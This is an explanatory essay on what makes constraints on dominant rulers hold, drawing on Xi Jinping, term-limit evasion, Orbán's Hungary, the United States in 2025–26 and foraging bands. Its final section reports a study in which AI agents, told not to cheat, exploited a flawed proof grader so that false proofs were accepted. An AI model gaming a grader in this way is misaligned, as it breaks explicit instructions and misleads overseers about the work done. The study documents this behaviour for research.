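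In October 2022 Xi began a third term as party leader at 69. General Zhang Youxia kept his Politburo seat at 72, while the premier, Li Keqiang, left at 67, although the age rule would have let him stay. The rule was meant to apply to everyone over the age limit, but Xi could now decide whom it applied to.

Zhang's exemption protected him only until January 2026, when the defense ministry announced that he was under investigation. By then the party had expelled or begun investigating five of the six generals who had joined Xi on the Central Military Commission in 2022. Outsiders don't know whether Xi was breaking up a threat or had stopped needing these men. Either way, the officers best placed to lead a revolt had lost their commands, and Xi remained in power in late 2026.

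### What Meng found in Africa

The Soviet and Chinese rules prohibited leaders from doing certain things but rarely strengthened possible challengers, which Meng thinks a constraint must do to work. In *Constraining Dictatorship*, a talk at Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, she described a study of 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 1960 to 2010. It records when each country adopted term limits and rules of succession, and how far presidents shared cabinet posts with other powerful people. A defense minister with a secure post can build loyalty in the army, and discontented officials can rally around a designated successor.

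Cameroon shows how this can work. Its first president, Ahmadou Ahidjo, made the prime minister his constitutional successor in 1979. When he resigned in 1982, the prime minister, Paul Biya, became president. Ahidjo stayed on as head of the ruling party and tried to keep control of the government. But the succession rule had given Biya the powers of the presidency, and he used them to stop Ahidjo from taking power back. Biya dismissed Ahidjo's allies, Ahidjo went into exile in 1983, and an attempted coup by members of the presidential guard failed the next year. The rule did little to constrain Biya himself, who had the constitution's term limit removed in 2008.

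Weak leaders are most likely to grant such posts and rules, so perhaps their weakness restrains them and the rules make no difference. Gehlbach and colleagues note that scholars still debate whether institutions in dictatorships have any independent effect.

Meng (2020), in *Constraining Dictatorship*, compares leaders who all started out weak. The regimes of those who created strong institutions did better than the regimes of those who did not. If weakness alone explained the results, the two groups should have done about equally well.

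This reply is good but not conclusive. The weak leaders who shared power may have differed from the others in ways that are hard to measure, such as political skill or their rivals' willingness to cooperate. Her outcomes also concern how well regimes last, and a regime can last without constraining its leader. Cameroon's regime, for example, has lasted since 1960 under only two presidents.

The better evidence that posts matter comes from leaders who tried to take them back after growing strong. Khrushchev could dismiss Zhukov in 1957 because Zhukov had no secure hold on the army, and Xi could dismiss his generals for the same reason. A post constrains a leader only if he can't easily take it away from its holder, and the leaders of both parties usually could.

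## Elected presidents and prime ministers: term limits, courts and elections

A dictator's colleagues often can't tell whether he has broken his agreement with them. A term limit removes most of that doubt, because everyone can tell when a president must leave office. If clear rules help people act together against a ruler, term limits should be among the easiest constraints to enforce.

### How sixty presidents tried to stay

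Versteeg, Horley, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, examined what presidents did when they reached their term limits. They found 234 final terms due to expire between 2000 and August 2018, in 106 countries. They generally counted an attempt to stay only if someone took concrete steps, such as proposing an amendment or going to court, and excluded jokes and rumors.

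The team found 60 attempts, about a quarter of the 234. The study reports the share as a third overall and about half outside the strongest democracies. The overall figure is apparently higher than a quarter because it counts only presidents who were still in office when their terms ran out.

| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Writing a new constitution and restarting the count | 5 | 5 |
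| Getting courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a successor the president could control | 6 | 2 |
| Postponing the election | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

None of the sixty simply ignored the limit, although Versteeg and colleagues list nine cases between 1870 and 1993 in which leaders did. Even Xi Jinping, whose government routinely ignores the constitution's promise of free speech, had China's term limit deleted before it applied to him. Because the rule was clear, presidents looked for a legal way around it, and two-thirds of those who tried found one.

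Some of these solutions were designed for one president. Rwanda's 2015 amendment limited future presidents to two five-year terms but first gave Paul Kagame an extra seven-year term, so that he could stay in office until 2034. In Tajikistan, the agreement that ended the civil war in 1997 included a limit of a single seven-year term, meant to give the other side a chance at the presidency. President Emomali Rahmon won a referendum in 2003 to extend the limit and another in 2016 to abolish it for himself. His former enemies had no way to enforce the limit once the war was over.

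### What stopped the other twenty

Fifteen of the twenty failures were attempts to amend the constitution, and in twelve of these the president met unexpected resistance. In 2014, protesters in Burkina Faso set fire to the parliament on the day it was due to vote on an amendment, and President Blaise Compaoré fled after 27 years in power. In Zambia in 2001, President Frederick Chiluba withdrew his support for an amendment the day before its introduction, when he realized it might fail. An amendment usually needs a public vote on a known date, so opponents can organize against it in advance.

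Courts did much less. Colombia's Constitutional Court was the only national court that stopped an attempt. President Álvaro Uribe had already secured one amendment that let him run again in 2006, and he was popular enough that he probably would have won a third term in 2010. The court struck down his plan for a referendum, and he left office. In Niger, the constitutional court ruled against President Mamadou Tandja in 2009, so he dissolved it and held his referendum anyway. The army overthrew him six months later. In 30% of the successful attempts, courts helped the president stay.

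Versteeg and colleagues conclude that broad resistance movements may protect term limits better than courts do. The evidence supports this, but presidents choose which method to try. A president who asks judges to reinterpret a limit has usually secured their support first, so the success of this method shows little about independent courts. Presidents who expect to lose may also never try. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana later admitted that he had wanted to stay but did nothing about it because he knew he would fail. The term limit constrained him, yet he is not among the sixty. Many of the others who left on time may not have wanted to stay, and the count does not distinguish them from people like Rawlings.

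Since 2018, leaders have kept trying to extend their time in office, with mixed results. In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele's party replaced the top judges, and he won a second term in 2024 despite a ban on immediate re-election. The legislature abolished presidential term limits in 2025 (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026, *Democracy Report 2026*). But in Senegal in 2024, the Constitutional Council overruled President Macky Sall when he tried to postpone the election for his successor by ten months. He complied, after large protests, and the opposition won.

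A term limit may be easier to enforce if it is less strict. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that would-be authoritarians are more likely to obey a rule that makes them leave for a while than one that bars them for life. Athens likewise made ostracism easier to accept by making the exile temporary. The risk is that the president keeps power while out of office. Vladimir Putin obeyed Russia's ban on a third consecutive term in 2008, ran the country as prime minister under Dmitry Medvedev, and returned to the presidency in 2012.

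### Why a strong leader might respect a legislature

Protests can defeat a president, but they don't explain why one who controls the police would respect a vote in parliament. *Constitutions as Credible Constraints on Despots* (Bandeira 2024) offers an explanation that doesn't require citizens to solve a coordination problem. In the model, a leader promises moderate taxes, citizens decide how much to produce, and the leader is then tempted to take more than he promised. To do so, he must either bribe enough legislators to pass the higher tax or repress those who block it, and the right constitution makes neither worthwhile.

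The legislators act out of self-interest. If the leader breaks his promise, citizens remove him and the legislators who supported him, and if he has not repressed his opponents, one of them takes his place. Refusing a bribe therefore gives a legislator a chance at the leader's job, so he will accept a bribe only if it is worth more than that chance.

Suppose the job is worth 100, repressing each opponent costs 2, and breaking the promise would gain the leader 60 even though he would lose office afterward. In a legislature of 100 that decides by simple majority, 50 opponents can block the tax. Each would have a 1-in-50 chance at the job, and that chance is worth 2, so bribing 51 members would cost 102. Repressing the 50 opponents would cost 100. Both cost more than the 60 he would gain, so the leader keeps his promise.

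| Members | Votes needed to pass | Opponents needed to block | Cost of bribing | Cost of repressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51 | 50 | 102 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 91 | 11 | 182 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 10,000 | 2 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 120 | 10 |

The leader will use whichever method is easier, so only the first legislature constrains him. A unanimity rule protects less than it seems to. It makes bribery prohibitively expensive, but it also lets a single opponent block him, and he can easily deal with one person. A small legislature has the same weakness.

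Secret votes make bribery much cheaper. If the leader bribes a few more members than he needs, no single vote decides the result, so each of them may as well take the money. Citizens also can't punish individual members, because nobody knows how each one voted.

In the model, the legislature must also include members who could plausibly replace the leader and whom he can't repress without consequences. Adding other members doesn't constrain him more. Bandeira suggests that a shortage of such people helps explain why copied constitutions often fail. Eswatini became independent in 1968 with a constitution that provided for a British-style parliament, and King Sobhuza II abandoned it less than five years later.

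This fits Meng's view that rules constrain a leader when they strengthen his possible challengers. But the model is purely theoretical and leaves out political parties. In practice, a legislator who opposes a popular leader of his own party may be much more likely to lose his seat than to become leader.

### How long constitutions last

In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied national constitutions since 1789 and estimated that a constitution has about an even chance of lasting nineteen years. Those that lasted longer tended to be detailed, fairly easy to amend, and drafted with the involvement of many groups.

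Ease of amendment helps a constitution survive because people who want a change don't have to replace the whole document. It also helps presidents who want to stay in office, so a constitution can last a long time without constraining them. Uganda's 1995 constitution has already lasted much longer than nineteen years, but Yoweri Museveni, president since 1986, had its term limit removed in 2005 and its age limit in 2017.

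Making the limit impossible to amend doesn't fully solve the problem. Tunisia did this in 2014, after the dictatorship of Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, but President Kais Saied replaced the entire constitution in 2022. The new constitution also has a two-term limit, which Saied has not yet reached.

### Hungary: the rules Orbán wrote and the election he lost

In Hungary, a two-thirds vote in the single-chamber parliament can change the constitution. In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and a small ally won 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats, so they could change it without anyone else's agreement.

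Hungary's governing party, Fidesz, began by weakening the courts that might have stopped it. The opposition used to have a say in nominating Constitutional Court judges through a parliamentary committee, but Fidesz changed the rules so that it could nominate them alone. When the court struck down a retroactive tax, parliament limited its power to review tax and budget laws. Parliament then enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15 and passed a new constitution in 2011. It also lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which forced out about a tenth of them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against this in 2012, but many never got their old posts back.

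Each of these changes followed the formal procedure for making laws, so Orbán's opponents had no single breach to rally against, much like the opponents of the Medici. Prime ministers had no term limit, so he never had to evade one. A new election law helped whichever party came first, and in 2014 Fidesz won 67% of the seats with 45% of the vote.

According to South China Morning Post's *Hungarian parliament rules out Orban return with 8-year limit for PMs* (2026), Péter Magyar ended Orbán's sixteen years in power in the April 2026 election. Magyar had belonged to Fidesz until 2024, so the successful challenger was again a former insider. Orbán clearly wanted to stay, but the election removed him even though he had weakened most other constraints on his power. His election law protected him only while his party came first.

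Magyar's side now has the two-thirds majority that Orbán once had. In June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, which *Ungarisches Parlament begrenzt Amtszeit des Regierungschefs* (Jungehuelsing, 2026) describes as fulfilling a campaign promise. *Maďarsko mení ústavu* (ta3, 2026) reports that the same amendment removed the Sovereignty Protection Office from the constitution. Orbán's government had created the office to investigate foreign influence, and critics said it harassed journalists and civic groups.

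Bayer (2026), in *Magyar erhöht Hürden für Orbán-Comeback*, points out that the eight-year limit counts Orbán's past terms and will also apply to Magyar. It therefore barred Magyar's main rival immediately but will not affect Magyar until 2034. If he still has two-thirds of the seats by then, he could repeal it.

In July parliament went further and gave itself the power to remove the president if he refuses to sign a constitutional amendment. New Vision's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026) reports a vote of 139 to 6, with Fidesz and its ally absent in protest. The July changes also set a twelve-year limit for members of parliament and a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges. The president, Tamás Sulyok, took office in 2024 under Orbán's majority, so the government can reasonably argue that it needed a way around officials loyal to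 its predecessor. But a later government could use the same rule against a president who was honestly trying to stop an abuse.

In Poland, the coalition that defeated the Law and Justice party in 2023 had no such majority, and Nord and colleagues note that it has struggled to undo some of its predecessor's changes.

### The United States in 2025 and 2026

Amending the United States Constitution requires a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and ratification by three-quarters of the states. President Donald Trump, who began his second term in January 2025, did not try to amend it. He used the powers of his office much more widely than earlier presidents had, and left it to others to stop him.

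**Congress** mostly did not constrain the president. Nord and colleagues count 225 executive orders in 2025 and only 49 laws, almost all on minor matters. The administration cancelled or redirected money that Congress had approved, and it fired the independent inspectors general of at least 17 agencies. They rate how well each country's legislature constrains its executive on a scale from 0 to 1, and the American score fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year, its lowest level in more than a century.

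Trump's party controlled both houses of Congress, and a Republican member who opposed him had almost no chance of taking his place and a good chance of losing the next primary election. In Bandeira's terms, most of these legislators were weak. Congress could still act when enough members saw a greater danger in staying loyal. In November 2025 the House voted 427 to 1 to make the Justice Department release its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, a step Trump had resisted for months.

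**The courts** did more to constrain Trump. Opponents filed over 600 lawsuits against his administration. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that he could not use an emergency-powers law to impose tariffs. He called the justices "fools" and imposed a new 10% tariff under a different law. That law caps tariffs at 15% and lets them last only 150 days unless Congress extends them, so the ruling limited his power to impose tariffs but did not end it.

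Other rulings favored him. In 2025 the Supreme Court limited individual judges' power to block a policy nationwide and let the administration withhold $4 billion in foreign aid. The administration also defied some lower-court orders and filed misconduct complaints against judges. The American score for judicial constraints fell from 0.90 to 0.84, much less than the score for Congress.

**The states** have their own officials, budgets and elections, which makes them harder to intimidate. When Trump sent National Guard troops to Chicago, Illinois sued, and in December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let him deploy them. He then withdrew the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland. But troops stayed in Memphis and went to New Orleans, where Republican governors welcomed them. The same president acted differently where a state objected, which is good evidence that the states' resistance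 mattered.

States also run congressional elections. In 2025 Trump urged Republican states to redraw their districts to gain seats. Texas did so, and in response California's voters approved a new map that favored the Democrats. In Indiana, 21 of the 40 Republicans in the state senate voted against a new map, although Trump had threatened to support challengers against them.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the November 2026 midterm elections, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). They take control in January 2027 and can then investigate the administration, refuse it money and reject its nominees. They can't easily pass laws over Trump's veto, and removing him would take two-thirds of the Senate. They also can't simply reverse what happened during the nearly two years that Trump governed with a Republican Congress. For example,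 about 300,000 federal employees left the government in 2025, and many will not return.

Trump has not finished his second term, so the American term limit remains untested. *The Twice and Future President* (Mulholland 2025) discusses the "Trump 2028" merchandise sold by Trump's company and possible loopholes in the limit. The Twenty-Second Amendment bars anyone from being *elected* president more than twice, and some lawyers think that a former president could return by becoming vice president first, though he would then need a president willing to step aside. In the worldwide count, leaders who relied on a loyal successor failed four times out of six.

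### How many countries are losing their checks

In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord and colleagues find that 44 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2025 and 18 more democratic, compared with 12 and 27 in 2005. The report comes from V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg that asks thousands of experts to rate individual countries. Between 2015 and 2025, legislatures became substantially weaker as a constraint on the executive in 21 countries and stronger in four. Freedom House, an American organization that uses its own ratings, found that political rights and civil liberties declined in 54 countries in 2025 and improved in 35, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Freedom House's Annual Report Shows the Dire State of Democracy Worldwide*.

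These ratings depend on judgment, which worries some political scientists. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2023) looked instead at facts that need little interpretation, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign that democracy had declined globally over the previous decade. They suggested that experts who keep hearing about a crisis of democracy may give their own countries lower ratings. They also acknowledged that leaders may have become subtler about undermining democracy, in which case simple counts would miss the damage. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, a later reply to commentators, they wrote that they had wanted to provoke a debate rather than settle the question.

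Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, published in V-Dem's own series. They surveyed 334 of the project's experts, 88% of whom thought that democracy had declined worldwide. To put global decline in some experts' minds, they asked roughly half about the world first and the rest about their own country first. On a scale where 0 means a substantial decline and 1 a substantial improvement, the first group rated the trend in their own country at 0.31 and the second at 0.35, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

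The experts also rated trends in local restaurants, and those who had first thought about global democracy were clearly more pessimistic (0.63 against 0.71). So the reminder affected their mood but had no clear effect on their judgment of democracy. This is reassuring, though one survey question is a much weaker influence than years of gloomy news, and the results don't rule out a moderate effect.

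Hungary is relevant to this dispute because V-Dem classified it as an electoral autocracy, a country that holds multiparty elections on unfair terms, at the end of 2025, and its government lost an election four months later. A government can lose an unfair election if it becomes unpopular enough, so counting defeated governments would make Hungary look like a healthy democracy even if its elections were unfair. Orbán's changes to the courts and the election law are a matter of record, whatever the experts think of them.

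Elections also account for most of the recent recoveries. V-Dem lists ten countries that are becoming more democratic again after a decline, and in six of them, including Brazil, Poland and Guatemala, the decline reversed when the opposition won an election. In Zambia, another of the six, voters removed an increasingly authoritarian president in 2021, but his successor has since restricted the press and the opposition, and V-Dem again rates the country as a borderline autocracy.

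## What separates the constraints that held from those that failed

Viktor Orbán rewrote Hungary's election law and gained control of its highest court, but he still needed votes, and in 2026 he did not get enough. By 1929 Stalin no longer needed any of the colleagues who had helped him defeat the others. Differences like this one recur across the cases, and six conditions could plausibly explain why some constraints held:

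- Outmatched: the other members together are stronger than the dominant member.
- Clear breach: everyone can see when it breaks a rule, and the rule is definite enough for them to agree that it did.
- Own means: those who check it have money, arms or a power of removal that it can't easily take away.
- Needed: it can't get what it wants without their cooperation.
- Early: they act before its lead grows too large.
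- Separate interests: they don't gain from the conduct they are supposed to stop.

The first ten constraints in the table held against at least one serious test, and the last eight failed theirs. The ratings describe the situation at the time of that test. A dash means the dominant member's lead was not growing.

| Dominant member | Check | Years it held | How it ended | Outmatched | Clear breach | Own means | Needed | Early | Separate interests |
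|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athenian politicians | Ostracism | About 70 | Fell out of use after 416 BC | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Roman generals before 133 BC | Short shared offices, Senate's money | Over 200 | Political violence, then private armies | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Doge of Venice | Councils and oath | 1172–1797 | French conquest | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
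| Genoa's clans | Podestà | 1194–1339 | Clans grew too strong for him | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Bruges | German merchants' boycotts | 1309 to about 1350, again from 1360 | A new boycott repaired the first breakdown | no | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |
| English monarchs after 1688 | Parliament's control of money and ministers | Since 1689 | Still in force | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
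| Duke of Mecklenburg | Imperial court, neighbors' troops | 1719–1728 | Court suspended him | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| United States in the WTO | Appeals court, rivals' tariffs | 1995–2019 | United States blocked new judges | yes | yes | partly | yes | – | yes |
| Khrushchev | Party colleagues | 1964 | They removed him | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Orbán | Election | 2026 | Voters removed him | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
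| Roman generals from 88 BC | Senate and tribunes | Off and on | Caesar won the civil war | no | yes | no | no | no | partly |
| The Medici | Offices filled by lot | 1328–1434 | They controlled the list of names | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| King John | Twenty-five barons | About 12 weeks | Annulment and civil war | partly | yes | yes | partly | – | yes |
| Athens in the Delian League | Council of allies | 24 at most | Council stopped meeting | partly | no | partly | no | no | partly |
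| Prussia | Imperial ban and army | Never | Defeat at Rossbach | partly | yes | yes | no | no | partly |
| France and Germany | EU deficit rules | 1997–2003 | Ministers suspended the procedures | partly | yes | yes | no | – | no |
| Stalin | Politburo | 1922–1929 | He removed his rivals | yes | no | partly | partly | no | no |
| Xi Jinping | Term limit, retirement ages | Until 2018 | Legislature deleted the limit | unclear | yes | no | no | no | no |

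The dominant member fully needed its checkers in eight of the ten cases where the constraint held and in none of the eight where it failed. The checkers had separate interests in nine of the cases that held and one that failed, and they had their own means in nine that held and three that failed. The two groups differed little in whether a breach was clear, which was true of seven of the ten cases that held and five of the eight that failed.

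These ratings are judgments by people who already know how each case ended. Knowing that a constraint failed makes it easy to conclude that its checkers were weak or compromised, so the real differences are probably smaller than the counts suggest. The individual cases therefore matter more than the totals.

### Does it help to outnumber the strongest?

Genoa fits the first condition well. The podestà kept the peace while he and one clan could defeat the other, and he failed when they no longer could. But Stalin's colleagues were together stronger than he was in 1924, and they still lost because they never united. The German merchants constrained Bruges by staying away, though they could not have defeated it in a fight. A group can therefore impose a penalty without being able to win a war.

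Foraging bands, which live by hunting and gathering and move several times a year, are another useful test because almost nobody in them has followers, a treasury or police. A typical band has 30 to 50 people, only about six of them adult hunters, so the rest can nearly always overpower any one man.

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm surveyed reports on such bands and on small tribes for a 1993 article and a 1999 book. He thinks humans, including foragers, readily form hierarchies, as the African great apes do. In his account, bands stay fairly equal because their weaker members act together to hold down anyone who tries to dominate them. He calls this a "reverse dominance hierarchy".

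The !Kung of the Kalahari Desert start restraining successful hunters very early. A hunter who has killed a large animal is supposed to say that he saw nothing much, and the people who help him carry it home complain about how thin it is. One !Kung healer told the anthropologist Richard Lee that a man who kills a lot of meat comes to see himself as a chief, and that "someday his pride will make him kill somebody." The owner of the first arrow to hit the animal distributes the meat. Hunters often trade arrows, so the owner may not have been on the hunt, and even the best hunter can't count on controlling the meat he brings in.

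The Hadza of Tanzania laughed at a man who tried to get others to work for him. If mockery fails, bands have stronger penalties. The Arapaho of North America let one chief keep his title but ignored his orders, and Geronimo's Apache followers left him when his policies became almost suicidal. Some groups killed men whom milder penalties did not stop. P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, which contains extracts from Boehm's article, reports such killings among the !Kung, in parts of northern Australia, and in South America, where a Yaruro chief was killed for making his own deals with outsiders.

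According to the same extracts, a community can do this readily only if the man has no bodyguards or loyal police. Suppose a band has six hunters, one of them twice as strong as any of the others. Alone, he has a strength of 2 against their 5. If two of them follow him, he has 4 against 3. A would-be ruler in a small group needs very few allies, which may be why the !Kung object to boasting long before anyone has been hurt. Where clans avenge their dead, killing him is also much riskier, unless his own clan does it.

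Boehm's evidence has a serious weakness, which he acknowledges. Information on the subject was too scarce for a careful sample of societies, so he used any source that had something useful. As a result, his collection probably contains too many groups that punished bullies. He also looked for small societies with powerful rulers, which partly protects against this bias, and found a handful among foragers who had settled down. But several hundred studies of foragers contain only a few detailed accounts of a political crisis. He thinks visiting anthropologists missed many others, though there may not have been many to see.

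Other researchers doubt that group punishment is the main thing keeping foragers relatively equal. In *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025) treat it as one of several processes, because people also demand a share of what others have, pool risks, and move away from those they dislike. According to Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought*, the two researchers found some inequality in even the most egalitarian groups.

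A strong man may fail to dominate simply because nobody can store wealth and anyone can leave, rather than because others restrain him. Boehm replies that settled farmers and herders, who can store wealth, often restrain their leaders in similar ways. The killings are better evidence of restraint, since the men had clearly tried to dominate others and were killed for it. His survey supports the idea that people can restrain their strongest member when they outmatch him, but it can't show how often they succeed. It also covers only small societies. Boehm excludes authoritative chiefdoms, kingdoms and early states from the pattern in a passage reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation*.

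### Clear rules and the means to enforce them

Clear rules seem to help people resist by making a breach obvious, but mainly when they already have the means and the will to act. The protesters who stopped Blaise Compaoré in Burkina Faso knew which day parliament would vote on his term limit. The opponents of the Medici never had such a day, because the family changed so few of the formal rules. Xi Jinping removed China's term limit publicly, but nobody was in a position to resist. Ostracism let the Athenians exile a man even if he had broken no rule, so they didn't need to wait for a breach.

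Parliament had such means after 1688 because the king could not collect most of his taxes without it. The generals on Xi's military commission commanded armies only as long as he let them keep their posts. This contrast supports the third condition, but King John's barons fit it less well. They had their own castles and soldiers and still could not make him keep Magna Carta. They could punish him only by civil war, whereas a later Parliament could force out a minister, so having penalties short of war may matter more than strength.

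An institution can sometimes rely on its other members to enforce its rulings. The WTO's judges had no power to punish anyone, but the United States lifted its steel tariffs because the EU was ready to impose tariffs in return. This kind of enforcement is less reliable because those members have to be willing to act. Hanover enforced the Holy Roman Empire's judgment against Mecklenburg, but later fought on Prussia's side when the Empire moved against Prussia.

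### Dependence, delay and shared interests

William III gave up a good deal to Parliament because only Parliament would pay for the war he wanted. In Florence, by contrast, the city needed Cosimo de' Medici's loans. Dependence doesn't explain Mecklenburg, where the duke did not need the neighbors who drove him out. They succeeded because they were much stronger than he was, an advantage that people facing a dominant member rarely have.

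Delay is probably most dangerous when the dominant member uses the time to become independent of the others. The Delian League is the clearest case of waiting too long. Its members gave up their ships one city at a time, and by the time most of them wanted to resist Athens, they had no means to do so. Caesar acquired his own money and soldiers during his years in Gaul, so when the Senate acted, it had little left to withhold from him. But Khrushchev's colleagues removed him after he had dominated them for seven years, and Hungary's voters removed Orbán after sixteen. Both men had weakened most of their opponents but still depended on people they did not fully control.

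The EU's deficit rules failed in 2003 because France and Germany shared an interest in weak enforcement, and each voted to spare the other. The Genoese tried to prevent such shared interests by forbidding the podestà to marry, trade or socialize in the city. But a constraint can also fail when the enforcers' interests are too opposed to those of the member they constrain. King John could expect the twenty-five barons to rule against him whatever he did, since some of them stood to gain by it. A dominant member is more likely to accept a check from people who would also lose something if the relationship broke down, as Parliament would have if William had lost his war.

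### Whom the constraints protected

Most of these constraints protected a fairly small group. Athenian citizens could exile their leading general, but women, slaves and foreigners had no vote, and the same citizens ruled an empire. Venice's nobles restrained the doge while shutting commoners out of the most profitable trade. Guilds that limited their richest masters admitted almost no women.

Even in foraging bands, equality held mainly among adult men. Boehm notes that authority could develop much more freely inside the family, and that husbands in many groups dominated their wives to some degree. When a visiting scientist asked who the chiefs were among the Ona, foragers at the southern tip of South America, a man named Kankoat replied, "The men are all captains and all the women are sailors."

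Weingast's game helps explain why this is so common. In the repeated version, group B defends group A because B may need A's help later. If the game also includes a group C that is too weak to help anyone, the ruler can take 6 from C, of which 3 is wasted, give 1 each to A and B, and keep 1. A and B are both better off, and defending C would not bring them any help later. A and B can keep defending each other against the ruler indefinitely while they and the ruler all profit from C.

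Excluding outsiders can even strengthen the constraint. The Venetian nobles had more to lose from an ambitious doge once they had reserved the galley trade for themselves. So a constraint can last for centuries and protect an institution's members well without helping anyone outside it.

Those who checked a dominant member also often became dominant themselves. Athens led the Greeks against Persia and then subjected its own allies. Parliament, after limiting the king, extended its own life by four years in 1716. Brezhnev helped remove Khrushchev for dominating his colleagues, then pushed out most of the men who had helped him do it. Stopping a dominant member usually requires someone to gather enough strength to defeat it, and they still have that strength afterward.

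Ostracism was a partial exception because some 6,000 citizens voted to exile a man and then went home, so no standing committee gained power. The vote could still help a rival, as it helped Pericles, but he had to win his elections separately. Venice achieved something similar by rotating nobles quickly through many overlapping boards, but the Council of Ten still gained great power even though its members served only a year at a time.

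### How far can eighteen cases support a general rule?

The eighteen cases can't show precisely which conditions separate the constraints that held from those that failed. Six conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and the cases cover only a few of these. The conditions also tend to occur together. A body with its own money is usually one that the ruler needs, so it is hard to say which of the two made a constraint hold. The cases are also not fully independent, since Genoa copied Venice in 1528 and the same few scholars developed both the theories and the best-known histories. Greif wrote about Genoa and the merchants of Bruges, and Weingast wrote about those merchants and England.

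A few cases can still disprove a claim that something is always necessary. Bruges shows that a constraint can hold even when the weaker side couldn't win a fight, and Orbán's defeat shows that a leader can still be defeated after sixteen years in power. Establishing what *usually* happens requires much larger samples that weren't selected for their interesting outcomes.

*The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Blaydes and Chaney, 2013) compares how long monarchs ruled in Western Europe and the Islamic world before 1500. Reigns were about equally long in the eighth century. After that, Christian kings began to rule longer than Muslim sultans, and the gap widened.

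Blaydes and Chaney attribute this to how rulers raised their armies. Western kings relied on local lords, who could bargain for concessions in return for military service. Sultans relied on *mamluks*, soldiers imported as slaves from non-Muslim lands, so they had less need to bargain with the local elite. This supports the condition that did best in the table, that the dominant member must need those who check it. It also suggests that accepting limits can make a ruler safer, as Tridimas's model of ostracism implies. Relying on mamluks carried its own risk, since in 1250 the mamluks of Egypt killed their sultan and took the throne.

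But the length of a reign is only an indirect sign of constraint. A king may last because his lords are content with the limits on him, or because they are afraid of him. Paul Biya has been president of Cameroon since 1982, and few people would call him tightly constrained. The study also covers many monarchs but essentially makes one comparison, between two regions that differed in many other ways, including their rules of succession. The political scientists Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell have found that European monarchs were less likely to be deposed where the eldest son inherited, which could account for part of the gap between the regions.

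Research on parliaments avoids some of these problems by comparing countries within Europe. The economic historians Jan Luiten van Zanden, Eltjo Buringh and Maarten Bosker counted how many years in each century parliaments met, from 1188 to 1789. Parliaments spread across most of western Europe until the sixteenth century, then declined in the south and center and became more active in Britain and the Netherlands. Meetings are also a rough measure of power, since China's legislature meets every year without restraining Xi. But a parliament that never meets can't restrain anyone, so the decline probably reflects a real loss of power.

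The economists Mauricio Drelichman and Hans-Joachim Voth argue that silver from the Americas made Spain's kings less dependent on the Cortes, the parliament of Castile, and so less willing to compromise with it. This again suggests that rulers accept limits when they need something from the people who impose them. Many medieval kings had to ask an assembly for money, but most of those assemblies, unlike the English Parliament, had lost much of their influence by 1789.

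## What groups of AI agents have done when members broke the rules

Since 2025, several research teams have rerun groups of AI agents with one rule changed. Historians can't do the same with Florence's election laws, so these experiments isolate the effect of a rule much better than any comparison in the historical record. However, the tasks were simple, and most of the groups existed for only minutes or hours.

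### A hundred agents and a flawed grader

In September 2026 Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published a case study that began as research on collaboration. They gave 100 AI agents 71 mathematics problems and a program that graded their proofs. According to Clark in *Import AI 472*, all the agents ran on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers told the agents not to cheat and warned them that cheaters would get no credit. The agents could post on a public board, send one another private messages, and read a shared library, to which the system added every accepted proof.

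After 57 minutes the agents had honestly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader and used it to get a false proof accepted. Other agents found such proofs in the library and copied the method. Within 27 minutes the grader had marked all 34 remaining problems as solved.

| Group | Agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Ignored the instruction and used the flaw |
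| Converts | 5 | Held back at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to use it and objected |
| Unaware | 62 | Never noticed |

The converts had reasons to change their minds. Each problem closed for good once an agent had an accepted proof, so an honest agent could lose all its work to a rival that cheated. The converts could also see that nobody was punishing the cheats. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* quotes one agent's conclusion that the warning "now appears to be a bluff."

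The objectors outnumbered the cheaters by 24 to 14 and could point to a clear rule, but they failed to stop the cheating. They warned others privately and publicly, proposed fixes for the grader, and asked the organizers to cancel the cheaters' credit. But nobody read the complaints channel during the run. The agents also had no way to challenge a proof, remove it from the library or penalize whoever had submitted it.

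At least one objector announced a boycott and stopped working on proofs. A boycott only left the cheaters with fewer rivals for the remaining problems, because they didn't need the objectors the way Bruges needed the German merchants who stayed away.

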